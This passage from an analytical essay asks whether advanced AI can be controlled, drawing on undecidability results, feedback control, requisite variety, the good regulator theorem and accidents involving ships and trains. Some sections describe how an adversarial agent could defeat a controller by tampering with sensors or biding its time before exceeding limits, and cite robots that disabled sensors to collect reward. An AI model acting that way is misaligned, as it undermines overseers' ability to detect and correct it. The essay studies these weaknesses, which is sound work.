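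If a system's running time and input length are both limited, someone could in principle check its output for every possible input. But an input of just 1,000 bits has about 10^301 possible values. Melo and colleagues accept that checking them all is hopeless, and suggest designing systems that can be checked in at most about 2^80 steps. A billion computers, each performing a billion steps a second, would need two weeks for that.

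They also propose a less demanding method, filtering the outputs. A second program, the judge, examines each output before it takes effect, and the system replaces any output that fails with an acceptable default. Nobody has to predict what the model will produce. Filtering takes extra computation, and the default answers may be less useful. The main difficulty, as they note, is writing the judge. A judge that sees only one output at a time could also miss harm that comes from a series of acceptable ones. The filter avoids undecidability altogether, but it needs a workable definition of harm, which Alfonseca and colleagues assumed at the start.

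Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that it is not enough for a program always to stop. He grants that exhaustive search can in principle check any fixed, finite system. But a system that rewrites itself might turn into any of infinitely many others, and according to a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950, no procedure can verify a property across all finite configurations. This result also concerns all cases, but engineers who allow only certain kinds of rewriting need to check only the configurations the system can reach. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that his theorem about self-modification may not cover a system limited to a small, fixed set of changes, though such a system would lose some ability to improve itself.

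He also claims that even if people know a system is safe now, no algorithm can determine whether it will still be safe after its next rewrite. He derives this from Rice's theorem, but the derivation fails on his own example. In that example, a system is "safe" if it answers every input, and the rewritten system can answer only the input 0, so it is always predictably unsafe. The undecidable question is whether the original system was safe, which the claim assumes is known. The claim is true for other kinds of rewriting. Suppose "safe" means answering question A properly, and the new version answers A the way the old one answered B. Then knowing that the old version answered A properly doesn't help, and no algorithm can predict for every system whether the new version will be safe.

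Gumbau Mezquita thinks using one AI to supervise another won't help, because a weaker supervisor would have blind spots and one strong enough to have none would need a supervisor itself. But a simple program can check a long proof written by a much more capable agent, since checking the steps of a proof is far easier than finding them. He also discusses this arrangement, and notes that it would prevent the agent from taking safe actions whose proofs were too complex for the checker. That is a real drawback, but the arrangement doesn't require an endless chain of supervisors, because the checker doesn't have to be generally intelligent.

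### Does Rice's theorem cover containment?

Fox disputes Alfonseca and colleagues' argument on other grounds. Rice's theorem applies only to properties that depend entirely on a program's inputs and outputs, and he argues that whether a machine is contained, moral or intelligent also depends on how it works. For example, two machines might give identical answers, but one first writes a secret in its memory and then erases it. Someone watching the memory could learn the secret, so only the other machine is contained. Fox also conjectures that intelligence requires a certain speed, since people would think less of a chatbot that took a year to reply. He agrees that containment is undecidable if it depends on outputs alone.

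This objection removes one proof of undecidability but doesn't show that anyone could build the detector. Fox proves that some properties that depend on a machine's inner workings are also undecidable, and his version of containment is probably one of them. A programmer could write a variant of HaltHarm that reveals a secret if a given computation finishes, and otherwise never writes the secret to memory. A perfect test for containment would then again solve the halting problem.

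Fox also makes a more useful point, which he takes from the AI researcher Stuart Russell. People decide what goes into the machines they build, so they don't have to work out how to control an arbitrary machine that they've been handed. But Fox adds that many modern deep learning models are black boxes to their own developers, and worries that future ones might as well have come from outer space. Developers choose a network's structure and training, but they don't write the rules it learns. So a trained network is neither an arbitrary program nor one designed to be easy to check. The theorems leave open whether people can verify such a network, which depends on what they can learn about it.

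### An order that nobody can follow

Yampolskiy's order "Disobey!", which a machine breaks by following it, uses self-reference in a similar way to the halting proof. He modelled it on the sentence "This sentence is false" and on Kurt Gödel's proof that mathematics contains statements that can be neither proved nor disproved. He distinguishes it from orders that are merely impossible to carry out, such as "draw a four-sided triangle".

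The paradox arises only if a machine accepts any sentence as an order. A lift has buttons for the floors and none that refers to obedience, so nobody can give it a contradictory order. A machine that understands speech could treat "Disobey!" as a mistake and ask what the person wants. It would not be following the order, but the person would lose nothing, because the order doesn't describe any result they could want.

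The paradox applies only to explicit control, in which the system obeys orders literally. Yampolskiy accepts that this is not desirable, partly because orders can be ambiguous or contradictory, so the paradox rules out a kind of control that hardly anybody wants. Ordinary conflicts between orders matter more. For example, a passenger may want to arrive by nine and never exceed the speed limit. If the car can't do both, it needs a rule about which order takes priority.

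### Stopping a program halfway

The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if people can predict it exactly only by running it step by step, as with some cellular automata. Alfonseca and colleagues similarly assume that a harm detector would have to simulate a program's whole run in isolation before allowing the program to act. If they are right, predicting what a program will do can take as long as running it, but someone who has to run it to find out can still stop it partway.

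A program starts with a whole number and prints it. If the number is even, the program halves it, and if it is odd, the program triples it and adds 1. It prints the result and repeats this until it reaches 1. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232, and nobody knows a general formula that gives the highest point from the starting number. A supervisor who wants the program never to print a number above 5,000 can check each number just before the program prints it. Starting from 27, the supervisor stops the program at step 67, when the next number would be 7,288. The supervisor enforces the limit without ever looking more than one step ahead.

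Computer scientists call a check of this kind an execution monitor. According to *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, earlier work by Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider shows that such monitors can enforce a policy only if every violation shows up within some finite time. The policy "never print a number above 5,000" meets this condition, but "always finish eventually" does not, because however long a program has been running, it might still finish.

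The monitor must also detect a forbidden step before it takes effect. This is easy when the rule limits the size of a number, but much harder when an agent sends an email that looks harmless and leads to harm a month later. To stop that email in time, the monitor would have to predict its consequences.

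## Can something be controlled without being predicted?

The supervisor who checks each number just before a program prints it never looks more than one step ahead. Engineers control many machines by having them respond to what has already happened, with the kind of feedback that Wiener saw in human action. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, turns the heating on if the room is too cold and off if it is too warm, and then measures again. It can't predict that someone will open a window or that ten guests will arrive, but it doesn't need to, because both events soon change the temperature it measures.

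The thermostat is a counterexample to the general idea that nothing can be controlled without knowing what it will do next. It does not directly refute the narrower premise that controlling an agent requires predicting its actions, because a room is not an agent. But much of that premise's appeal comes from the general idea, which is false. Control engineering gives fairly exact conditions under which a system can be controlled without being predicted.

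### Keeping a tank at the right temperature

Suppose that a tank of chemicals has to stay at a certain temperature. Let x(t) be the number of degrees by which it is too hot at step t, u(t) the heating or cooling that a controller applies, and w(t) an unpredictable push from outside, never larger than 1 in either direction. The temperature follows the rule

x(t+1) = 1.5x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

The factor 1.5 makes the tank unstable. When the tank is too hot, the chemicals react faster and heat it further, so with no input, a deviation grows by half at each step. After a single push of 1, the deviation is 1, then 1.5, then 2.25, and by the 21st step it is above 3,000.

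Now let the controller measure x(t) and apply u(t) = −1.5x(t). The first two terms cancel, which leaves x(t+1) = w(t). The deviation therefore never exceeds 1, although the controller foresaw none of the pushes. Four arbitrary pushes show the difference:

| Step | Push | Deviation with no input | Controller's input | Deviation with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 1.1 | −1.5 | −0.4 |
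| 3 | 0.8 | 2.45 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4.18 | −1.2 | 0.5 |

Foresight would still help. If the controller could measure each push before it took effect, it could apply −1.5x(t) − w(t) and hold the deviation at exactly zero. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, use a cow to illustrate the difference between reacting to an error and acting before it occurs. If a cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. But when icy air blows past the cow, its blood gets warmer without cooling first, because nerves in the skin have already sensed the cold. Conant and Ashby call reacting to errors "primitive" and inferior because it always leaves some variation.

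Ashby explained why in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). A regulator that works by error gets information about disturbances only from the errors they cause, so removing all error would cut off that information. Yampolskiy argues against controllability partly by quoting Ashby's conclusion that such a regulator can never be 100 per cent efficient. The conclusion is correct, but in the tank the inefficiency amounts to a deviation of at most one degree, which is harmless if the tank can tolerate five.

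Ashby adds that small errors give the regulator the information it needs to prevent large ones. This works when harm is gradual, as when an animal becomes more and more dehydrated before it dies of thirst. It doesn't work when the first error is fatal, which is why a mouse has to run when it notices the cat rather than wait for the claws to strike. So control by feedback depends less on whether anyone foresaw an agent's first serious error than on whether people could recover from it.

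### How feedback fails

The scheme for the tank relies on five conditions:

- The controller can measure the quantity that matters.
- Its inputs are strong enough (control authority).
- It measures and acts quickly, compared with how fast deviations grow.
- It knows roughly what its inputs do.
- The surprises have a limit.

Suppose first that each measurement is one step old. From the old measurement and a record of its last input, the controller can work out what the deviation would be now if there had been no push in between. Its estimate is wrong by that one push. The tank then multiplies the error by 1.5 and a new push adds up to 1, so the deviation can reach 2.5. If the measurement is d steps old, the limit is

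1 + 1.5 + 1.5² + … + 1.5^d = 2(1.5^(d+1) − 1)

| Age of the measurement, in steps | Largest possible deviation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 4.75 |
| 4 | 13.2 |
| 10 | 171 |

These figures assume that the controller makes the best possible use of old measurements. If it treats a one-step-old measurement as current, its corrections make things worse. After a single push of 1, with no further pushes, the deviation swings to −2.8 at step 5, 6.0 at step 9 and −11.7 at step 12. These results illustrate Wiener's worry about fast machines. If deviations grow by half every six seconds, an overseer who needs a minute to read a report is ten steps behind, which is the last row of the table.

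A controller fails less gradually when its inputs are too weak. To hold the deviation within 1, it needs inputs of up to 1.5, because a deviation of 1 grows to 1.5 and the controller has to cancel all of it. Suppose the strongest input is only 1.4. If the tank starts at the right temperature and every push is 1 in the same direction, the deviation goes 1, 1.1, 1.25, 1.48, and is above 3 after seven pushes. Once the deviation is above 2.8, it grows by more than 1.4 at each step before any correction, so the controller can't bring it back even if the pushes stop. A controller that is only 7 per cent too weak may therefore work for a long time and then fail completely.

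The size of the surprises matters for the same reason. If the controller's strongest input is 1.5, it can't correct a single push of 4. It can reduce the next deviation only to 4.5, and the one after that to 5.25.

The scheme tolerates more error in the expected effect of the inputs. If they have only 80 per cent of that effect, the deviation can reach about 1.43. The deviation stays bounded as long as the true effect is between a third and five thirds of the expected one. But if the wires are reversed, so that cooling heats the tank, the deviation triples at every step. And if the sensor is stuck at zero, the controller never acts.

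None of the five conditions requires a forecast of the next push. But two of them require the controller's designer to predict roughly what an input will do and how large an unexpected push can be, so the claim that control requires prediction is partly true.

### How much does a controller have to know?

Ashby's *law of requisite variety* limits what a regulator can do with too few responses. According to *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry on the Principia Cybernetica website, a regulator that reacts in the same way to two different disturbances will get two different results. To cancel every disturbance, it therefore needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances. In symbols,

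V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

where V(D), V(R) and V(E) are the variety of the disturbances, the responses and the results, and K is the variety that passive buffering, such as the insulation of a house, absorbs. Variety here is the logarithm of the number of possibilities.

For example, suppose the disturbance is a whole number from 1 to 8, and the regulator chooses a number to subtract from it, trying to get the same result every time. If it can subtract any whole number from 1 to 8, it can always get 0. If it can subtract only 2, 4, 6 or 8, the best it can do is keep the result to 0 or −1. Measured in bits (logarithms to base 2), the disturbances then have a variety of 3, the responses 2 and the results 1, as the law requires when there is no buffering.

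Yampolskiy cites the law as a requirement for controlling an advanced AI system. A smarter agent can find more ways to act, so its overseer seems to need a matching range of responses. But the law assumes that the same response to two different disturbances gives two different results, which is often false. A bolt on a door, for example, stops every burglar who can't break it, whatever his plan. The overseer can also accept a range of results, or use buffering to keep disturbances out. The law is a serious obstacle mainly for an overseer who wants to answer each of the agent's moves with a separate response.

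A second result concerns how much information the controller needs. Suppose the tank's controller receives one bit per step, which indicates whether the tank is too hot or too cold but not by how much. It applies −3 if the tank is too hot and +3 if it is too cold. If the deviation is between 0 and 4, the tank stretches this range to between 0 and 6, the input shifts it to between −3 and 3, and the push widens it to between −4 and 4. The same reasoning applies with the signs reversed if the tank is too cold, so the deviation never exceeds 4 in either direction. The controller can therefore handle infinitely many possible pushes with only two responses, although the deviation varies over a wider range.

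The *data-rate theorem* gives the smallest rate of information that allows a system to be stabilised. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) states it for linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes. The minimum is the sum of the base-2 logarithms of the system's growth factors above 1. For the tank this is log₂ 1.5, or about 0.58 bits a step, because each step stretches the range of possible deviations by 1.5 and a message of R bits can cut it by a factor of 2^R at most. Three bits every five steps are just enough, since the range grows by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and three bits distinguish 8 cases. One bit every two steps is too little, since the range grows by 1.5², or 2.25, and one bit distinguishes only 2.

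The minimum data rate depends on how fast deviations grow, not on how complex the cause of the pushes is. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) studies the case where engineers don't know the system's parameters exactly. *Stabilizing a system with an unbounded random gain* (2018) shows that even a system whose growth is unpredictable can be stabilised with a limited number of bits. If results like these carried over to AI, an overseer might need far less information than the agent uses in its thinking. They probably don't carry over directly, because they assume that someone can measure the deviation, and nobody has a sensor that measures harm. For nonlinear systems, the 2019 paper also stresses that keeping a system near one point is a fundamentally different problem from stabilising it from any starting state.

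### Must a good regulator be a model?

In 1970 Conant and Ashby claimed that nothing can regulate a system well unless it is itself a model of the system. This third result seems more damaging to the case for control without prediction, because Yampolskiy relies on it to claim that control requires a model.

What Conant and Ashby prove is much narrower. A system is in some state S, a regulator responds with R, and the two together determine an outcome Z. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of Z as small as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are:

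H(Z) = Σ p(z) × log₂( 1 / p(z) )

They prove that the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same state of the system.

Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, works through a case with three equally likely states. One regulator responds correctly to two of them but tosses a coin in the third, so it gets the usual outcome 5 times in 6 and another outcome once in 6. The outcome's entropy is about 0.65 bits. If the regulator instead always chooses the response that leads to the usual outcome, the entropy falls to zero. The general proof uses the same idea. Whenever a regulator's random choice affects the outcome, always choosing the response that leads to the likelier outcome lowers the entropy, so the regulator wasn't optimal. If the choice doesn't affect the outcome, the randomness only adds complexity, so the simplest regulator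 leaves it out.

This has little to do with models in the ordinary sense. Harwood points out that a regulator can satisfy the theorem by giving the same response in every state, without modeling anything. The theorem also judges regulators by low entropy, which isn't the same as success. In an example Harwood borrows, a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350 °F (about 177 °C) counts as an excellent regulator. John Wentworth complains in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that the proof also gives the regulator perfect knowledge of the system's state. Conant and Ashby themselves concede that a regulator that isn't a model can be just as successful, and say only that it must be unnecessarily complex.

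Other critics also question the theorem. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that the definition of an internal model is so broad that it includes systems that don't use one, so the theorem isn't evidence that agents need internal models. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) objects that the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) notes complaints that the definitions are loose and that the proof doesn't clearly establish the main claim.

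Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) try to rescue the slogan in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. They call an agent a good regulator if the agent and its environment, once in some set of acceptable states, never leave it. For the tank, that set is the deviations between −1 and 1. They prove that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. But the beliefs are partly the observer's own interpretation, and they may be trivial. Even a thermostat has a model in this sense, so the theorem can't show that an overseer needs a detailed one.

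Wentworth's repair gives the slogan more content by showing that a regulator has to store a real model of the system, in the form of probabilities for its possible states, if four conditions hold. The regulator must decide optimally. It must receive information at more than one time and keep the earlier part until it decides. It must have a reason to store as little information as possible. And later information must be able to determine which of many different tasks it faces, so that nearly anything it learned earlier might matter. Someone overseeing a versatile AI system is closer to this situation than a thermostat is. But the result is about optimal decisions, and an overseer may be content with a system that stays within safe limits.

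The tank's controller contains some knowledge of the tank, namely the number 1.5. If its measurements are delayed, it needs more, because it has to work out the tank's current state from past measurements. But it has no model of the people and machines that cause the pushes in either case.

### Chaos and roulette

A chaotic system follows fixed rules, but small differences in its starting state soon become large. Take a number between 0 and 1, multiply it by 1 minus itself, multiply the result by 4, and repeat. An error of one billionth in the starting number roughly doubles at each step on average, so after about 30 steps a forecast is useless.

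In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that small, well-timed changes to one adjustable setting can keep a chaotic system in a regular motion. A chaotic system comes close to many regular motions but doesn't stay near any of them, because they are unstable. In the example, the simplest regular motion is staying at 0.75, since 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.75. A number slightly off, such as 0.751, moves to about 0.748 and then further from 0.75.

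Suppose the controller can change the multiplier, normally 4, by at most 0.1. It waits until the number comes within about 0.009 of 0.75, which usually takes at most a few hundred steps. If the number is then 0.751, the controller raises the multiplier to about 4.011, and the next number is 0.75. From then on, tiny corrections keep it there.

The controller couldn't have predicted when it would be able to act or what path the number would take before then. It does have to know the regular motion in advance and predict the effect of its own correction one step ahead. Once it has the number under control, anyone can predict the number, so in this case predictability is a result of control.

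A casino relies on averages. Of the 37 pockets on a European roulette wheel, 18 are red, 18 are black and one is green. A gambler who bets €1 on red wins €1 with probability 18/37 and loses the stake with probability 19/37, so the casino gains 1/37 of the stake on average, or about 2.7 per cent. It loses almost half of these bets. But over 10,000 of them, each on a separate spin, it expects to gain about €270, and the chance of an overall loss is only about 1 in 300.

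The casino has no control over the ball, but it controls its income by fixing the payouts and setting a maximum stake. Without a maximum stake, one lucky gambler with €10 million could wipe out years of profit, so it serves the same purpose as the limit on the pushes in the tank.

The margin also depends on the gamblers knowing no more about the wheel than the casino does. Ashby observed that a machine can look random to one observer and determinate to another. If a computer works from a tape of random numbers, its output is unpredictable to most people but not to someone who has a copy of the tape. In roulette, a fair wheel stops at each number once in 37 spins on average, and a bet on a single number pays 35 to 1. If a worn wheel stops at one number more often than once in 36 spins, a gambler who notices has an edge over the casino.

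### Disturbances that study the controller

Unlike the weather a thermostat responds to, a smarter agent might learn how the system controlling it works and look for weak points. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* recounts Wiener's comparison between a demon that lashes out at random and one that adapts its behaviour like a game player. The second is more dangerous, even if it adapts mechanically, without conscious thought.

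Engineers can prepare for such an opponent by worst-case control. They specify everything that the disturbance could do, and choose the input that gives the best result against the most harmful possibility. In the tank, the worst push always has strength 1 and acts in the direction of the existing error, so the largest possible next deviation is

|1.5x(t) + u(t)| + 1

This is smallest when u(t) = −1.5x(t), which is the rule the controller already uses. The deviation therefore never exceeds 1 against any opponent, including a superintelligent one that has read the controller's program. Intelligence gives the opponent no advantage here, because it can only choose a number between −1 and 1, and the controller can handle any number in that range.

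A guarantee based on averages is weaker. If measurements are four steps old and the pushes are random, with every value between −1 and 1 equally likely, the typical deviation is about 3.9. An opponent can raise it to 13.2 and keep it there by always pushing at full strength in the same direction. The slightly weak controller, whose strongest input is 1.4, does even worse, because it never recovers if the first seven full-strength pushes all go the same way. That would happen only once in 64 trials if coin tosses decided the directions, but an opponent would make it happen every time.

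Worst-case control requires enough authority to counter an attack that may never come, and its guarantees hold only if the engineers have described the opponent's options correctly. The equation for the tank allows the opponent only to push the temperature, but a real opponent might also tamper with the sensor. If it can falsify each reading by up to 1 degree, the largest deviation rises from 1 to 2.5, and if it can make the sensor always read zero, the deviation has no limit. It might also delay the signal, weaken the cooling or persuade the operator to choose a different temperature. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* mentions stories of robots that learned to earn their reward for finishing a job by disabling the sensors that would have detected more work. The robots didn't have to be hostile to do this, because the sensors were an obstacle to their goal.

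Past experience is also much weaker evidence when the pushes come from an adversary. If they come from the weather and none in ten years of records was larger than 1, there is good reason to expect that the next one won't be much larger. An agent that wants to defeat the controller could stay within the limit for ten years and then exceed it. For such an agent, the limit has to be based on what the agent is unable to do, such as push harder than its motor allows.

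### Having and losing control

Engineers usually take the goal, such as a target temperature, as given. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, count choosing goals as part of control. They complain that people who write about losing control of AI rarely define control, and they define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goals must not be certain to be met anyway, so people don't control the sunrise just because it reliably happens every day.

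On their account, a controller needs four things. The first is the ability to set goals and replace those that fail. The second is a working control loop that repeatedly senses, decides and intervenes. The third is requisite variety, which they extend to cover the strength and timing of responses as well as their number. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks it, and so does a thermostat that measures the temperature once a year. They also distinguish what a system can do from what it will do, since a powerful heater has limited use if someone has set it never to run at full power. The fourth is sufficient alignment between the overall goal and the goals of any people or machines that help achieve it.

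People lose control, at least partly, when any of the four fails. A group may become unable to agree on goals, or may keep pursuing one that has become unattainable. Sensors may give distorted or late readings, and decision-makers may freeze. Many small disturbances together may overwhelm a system that could handle each one separately. Subordinates may drift towards their own goals, or pursue a measurable stand-in for the real goal. Chin and colleagues also say that the decision-maker needs a good model of its environment. They cite Conant and Ashby's theorem for this, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

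Some of their examples, unlike the tank, involve controlling agents. A delivery company doesn't decide how its drivers steer or in what order they unload parcels, and it couldn't predict these actions in detail. It still controls whether the parcels arrive on time, mostly through constraints and incentives such as a bonus for meeting a target. A driver may well be smarter than the manager. This example is better evidence than a thermostat against the premise that controlling an agent requires predicting its actions. But the drivers want to be paid and can do only limited damage, so the company never faces an opponent that is both hostile and very capable. Chin and colleagues write that giving subordinates more freedom helps them deal with the unexpected but also gives them more opportunity to work against the company's goals.

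They conclude that nobody ever has absolute control, because no goal is certain, no control loop is perfect and no system can deal with every possible disturbance. Yampolskiy's finding that no form of control over AI gives complete certainty would then also apply to controlling a delivery truck. They also treat control as relative to a person and a level, so the company can control its deliveries without controlling which lane a driver chooses.

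People can lose control because of AI without any AI system gaining it. If courts receive more fabricated evidence than they can examine, they can no longer reliably reach just verdicts, even though the programs that produced the evidence control nothing and are far from superintelligent. Conversely, people could keep control of what they care about, such as a reliable supply of food, without directly controlling every AI system.

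A weakness of the definition is that it leaves "plausibly" and "reliably" to be settled case by case. A society that gave up every goal an AI system had put out of reach might still achieve all its remaining goals. Chin and colleagues do count replacing productive goals with unproductive ones as a loss of control, but applying that test requires someone to judge which goals were worth keeping.

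## How are ships, trains, planes and rockets kept under control?

Unlike a delivery company's drivers, ships, trains, planes and rockets can't make plans of their own, but they are far stronger than the people who operate them. The container ship Dali displaced 112,383 metric tons when it left Baltimore in March 2024, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge*. At 8.9 knots, about the speed of a leisurely cyclist, a ship of that weight has roughly 1.2 billion joules of kinetic energy. A labourer working at a steady 100 watts would need four and a half months without a break to do that much work.

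A crew can control a large ship that they could not hold back by force, because small inputs, such as turning a wheel, direct much larger forces from the engine and the moving water.

### Ships

When a rudder swings to one side, the water flowing past it pushes the stern the other way. The hull then meets the water at an angle, and the much larger force of the water on the hull turns the ship. A heavy ship is slow to start turning and keeps turning for a while after the helmsman centres the rudder. A beginner who waits until the bow reaches the right heading before easing the rudder will overshoot, first one way and then the other.

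Nicolas Minorsky, a naval engineer who had emigrated from Russia to the United States in 1918, published an analysis of automatic steering in 1922. Bennett (1984), in a history of control engineering, ranks his paper with those of Maxwell, Routh and Hurwitz, who worked out in the nineteenth century when feedback makes a machine unstable. Lecture slides from Lund University give Minorsky's model of a ship, which in modern notation is

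J × d²θ/dt² + D × dθ/dt = K × δ

Here θ is how far the ship is off its heading, δ is the rudder angle, J is the ship's inertia, D is its resistance to turning and K is the strength of the rudder.

Minorsky drew on what good helmsmen do. They use more rudder when the ship is further off course. They also watch how fast it is swinging, and turn the rudder the other way before the bow reaches the right heading. If a steady wind keeps pushing the bow to one side, they hold some rudder against it. As a formula, this is

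δ = −(a × θ + b × ∫θ dt + c × dθ/dt)

where a, b and c are positive numbers that the designer chooses. The a term responds to the present error, the b term to the error that has built up over time, and the c term to how fast the error is changing.

To see what the c term does, leave out b and put the formula into the model:

J × d²θ/dt² + (D + Kc) × dθ/dt + Ka × θ = 0

The ship settles back on its heading only if D + Kc is positive. Many supertankers are unstable, meaning that D is negative and a slight turn grows by itself. If the autopilot responds only to the present error (c = 0), such a ship swings from side to side in wider and wider arcs. With a large enough c, the swings die out. A helmsman can also steady the ship by hand, but has to notice a very small rate of turn and correct it in time.

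The b term corrects for a steady wind. Suppose countering the wind takes 3 degrees of rudder, and the autopilot applies 1 degree of rudder for each degree of error. Without the b term, the ship settles 3 degrees off course, because the autopilot doesn't apply enough rudder until the error is that large. With it, the autopilot keeps adding rudder as long as any error remains, so the ship returns to its heading.

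An autopilot can use information that a person misses. According to the patent *Automatic steering device*, the ship's angular acceleration "entirely escapes" the helmsman's notice, so a device that responds to it can steer more finely. But an autopilot can also respond too much. According to the Lund slides, rudder movements too quick for the ship to follow only add drag and wear out the steering gear. Designers therefore filter them out.

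The US Navy's 1922 trial of Minorsky's method was "Successful but never pursued", according to the slides. Bennett writes that as controllers of the same kind spread through factories, many of the engineers who published analyses of them did not know that Minorsky had already done the work.

None of this helps if the rudder cannot move. At 1:25 a.m. on 26 March 2024, the Dali was about 3,200 feet from Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge when a wire in its main switchboard lost contact. According to WorkBoat's *NTSB loose wire was root cause of Baltimore bridge collapse*, a label around the wire had kept it from going all the way into its socket since the ship was built a decade earlier.

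The NTSB found that the lights went out and the pumps that moved the rudder stopped. Eight seconds later the main engine shut down automatically because its cooling pump had also lost power. The helmsman told the pilot that the ship still had steering, although it had none. An electrician restored power by hand after 58 seconds. If the crew had left the breakers in automatic mode, power would have returned within 10 seconds.

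The power failed again about a minute later. The crew had been fueling the generators with a pump meant for flushing pipes, which did not restart by itself after a blackout. The same pump had helped cause a blackout in port the day before. An emergency generator kept the rudder working this time, but the propeller had stopped, and a rudder has much less effect without the propeller pushing water past it. When the pilot ordered an anchor dropped, the crewman at the bow could not release the brake. The ship hit a pier 4 minutes and 9 seconds after the first blackout, and six road workers on the bridge died.

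In the tank example's terms, the crew had lost control authority, and the ship was too close to the bridge for them to regain it in time. On the open sea, the same blackout would probably have been only a nuisance. The engine's automatic shutdown made things worse, because its designers had set it to protect the engine from overheating even if that endangered the ship.

People still controlled some of the consequences. The pilot had the bridge closed, and police stopped traffic early enough that the last vehicles cleared the bridge 48 seconds before the impact, but nobody warned the road workers. The bridge's owner could also have acted years earlier. The NTSB calculated that the bridge's risk of collapse from a ship strike was almost 30 times the accepted threshold, and found that the owner had never done this calculation.

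### Trains

A train driver cannot steer. The rails fix the route and a dispatcher sets the switches, so the driver controls only the speed, and the main problem is stopping in time. If the brakes slow a train at a constant rate a, a train moving at speed v stops after a distance of

v² / 2a

Doubling the speed quadruples the stopping distance. If a freight train slows by 0.15 metres per second every second, it needs about 270 metres to stop from 20 mph and 1,070 metres from 40 mph. Trains often need more distance to stop than the driver can see, so railways use signals to show whether the track ahead is clear.

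Many railway signals work by sending a small current through the rails of each stretch of track. The current holds a relay in place, which keeps the signal green. When a train enters the stretch, its wheels short the circuit, the relay drops and the signal turns red. Power cuts and most breaks in a rail have the same effect.

A driver may still miss a red signal. On some underground railways, a red signal raises an arm beside the track that opens a brake valve on any train that passes. In newer systems, a computer on the train calculates the stopping distance and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't brake in time. The US Congress required such a system on many main lines in 2008, after a commuter train ran through a red signal in Chatsworth, California, and 25 people died in the collision. The railways took until the end of 2020 to finish installing it.

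The brakes also respond to failure by stopping the train. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054* describes how they work. A compressor on the locomotive keeps the air in a pipe along the whole train at about 90 pounds per square inch, and every car carries its own tank of compressed air. To brake, the driver lets air out of the pipe. A valve on each car reacts to the falling pressure by releasing air from the tank, which presses the brake shoes against the wheels. If the train breaks in two, the pipe tears, the pressure collapses and both halves brake automatically.

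The report describes an accident in which the pressure fell too slowly for this to work. On the night of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a train on a 0.92 per cent slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The train carried 7.7 million litres of crude oil and weighed about 10,290 tons, so gravity pulled it downhill with a force of about 95 tons.

The engineer set hand brakes on seven vehicles. The company's rules required at least nine, and the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary* concludes that the train needed between 17 and 26. He did the required test of whether the hand brakes would hold the train, but he left the locomotives' air brakes on. Together, the two sets of brakes held the train, and he took this as evidence that the hand brakes alone were enough.

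He left one locomotive running, which kept the air brakes supplied. It caught fire after he left, and firefighters shut it down, following the railway's instructions. This stopped its compressor, and air leaked from the brake pipe at about 1 psi a minute. The valves on the cars respond only to a faster drop, so the automatic brakes never came on. The pressure holding the locomotives' brakes fell from about 70 psi to 27, and shortly before 1 a.m. the train began to roll. It reached 65 mph and derailed in the centre of the town, where the oil caught fire and 47 people died. The train weighed about a twelfth as much as the Dali, but at that speed it had more than three times as much kinetic energy.

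The automatic brakes could handle a torn pipe but not a slow leak, even though the leak would eventually disable the train's air brakes just as completely. An off switch makes a machine safe only if the machine is safe when it is off, and switching this locomotive off made the train more dangerous because the running engine was helping to hold it in place.

The siding next to the parked train had a derail, a purely mechanical device that sits on the rail and throws runaway cars off it before they can reach the main line. No derail protected the town from a train on the main line.

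Canadian railways also had a warning before the Lac-Mégantic runaway. In December 2011, an iron ore train stopped on a steep slope in northern Quebec, and its driver secured it with hand brakes. An hour later it started moving and ran for almost 15 miles, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Defective brakes, inadequate inspections led to freight train runaway in northern Quebec* (2013). The board published this less than six months before Lac-Mégantic. After that accident, it called for additional physical defences.

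### Planes

A conventional airliner partly steadies itself. If a gust lifts the nose, the air strikes the tailplane at a steeper angle and pushes the tail up, which brings the nose down again. The plane corrects small disturbances even if the pilot does nothing. It can still drift off course, though, and flying by instruments is tiring. Åström notes in *Ships and Aerospace* that Lufthansa wanted automatic direction control in the 1920s so it could keep to its schedules in all weather.

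A stable plane resists its pilot's inputs as well as gusts, and its tail usually adds drag. Some fighters are therefore designed to be unstable, and computers keep them in the air. NASA's experimental X-29, which first flew in 1984, needed up to 40 corrections a second. If a deviation doubled every 0.15 seconds, it would quadruple in the time a pilot with a 0.3-second reaction time took to respond, but grow by only about 12 per cent in the fortieth of a second between computer corrections. The pilot decides where the plane should go and does not need to know how each control surface will move.

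If such computers fail, the plane may crash. Regulators therefore require that any failure that could destroy an airliner be "extremely improbable", which they take to mean about once in a billion flight hours.

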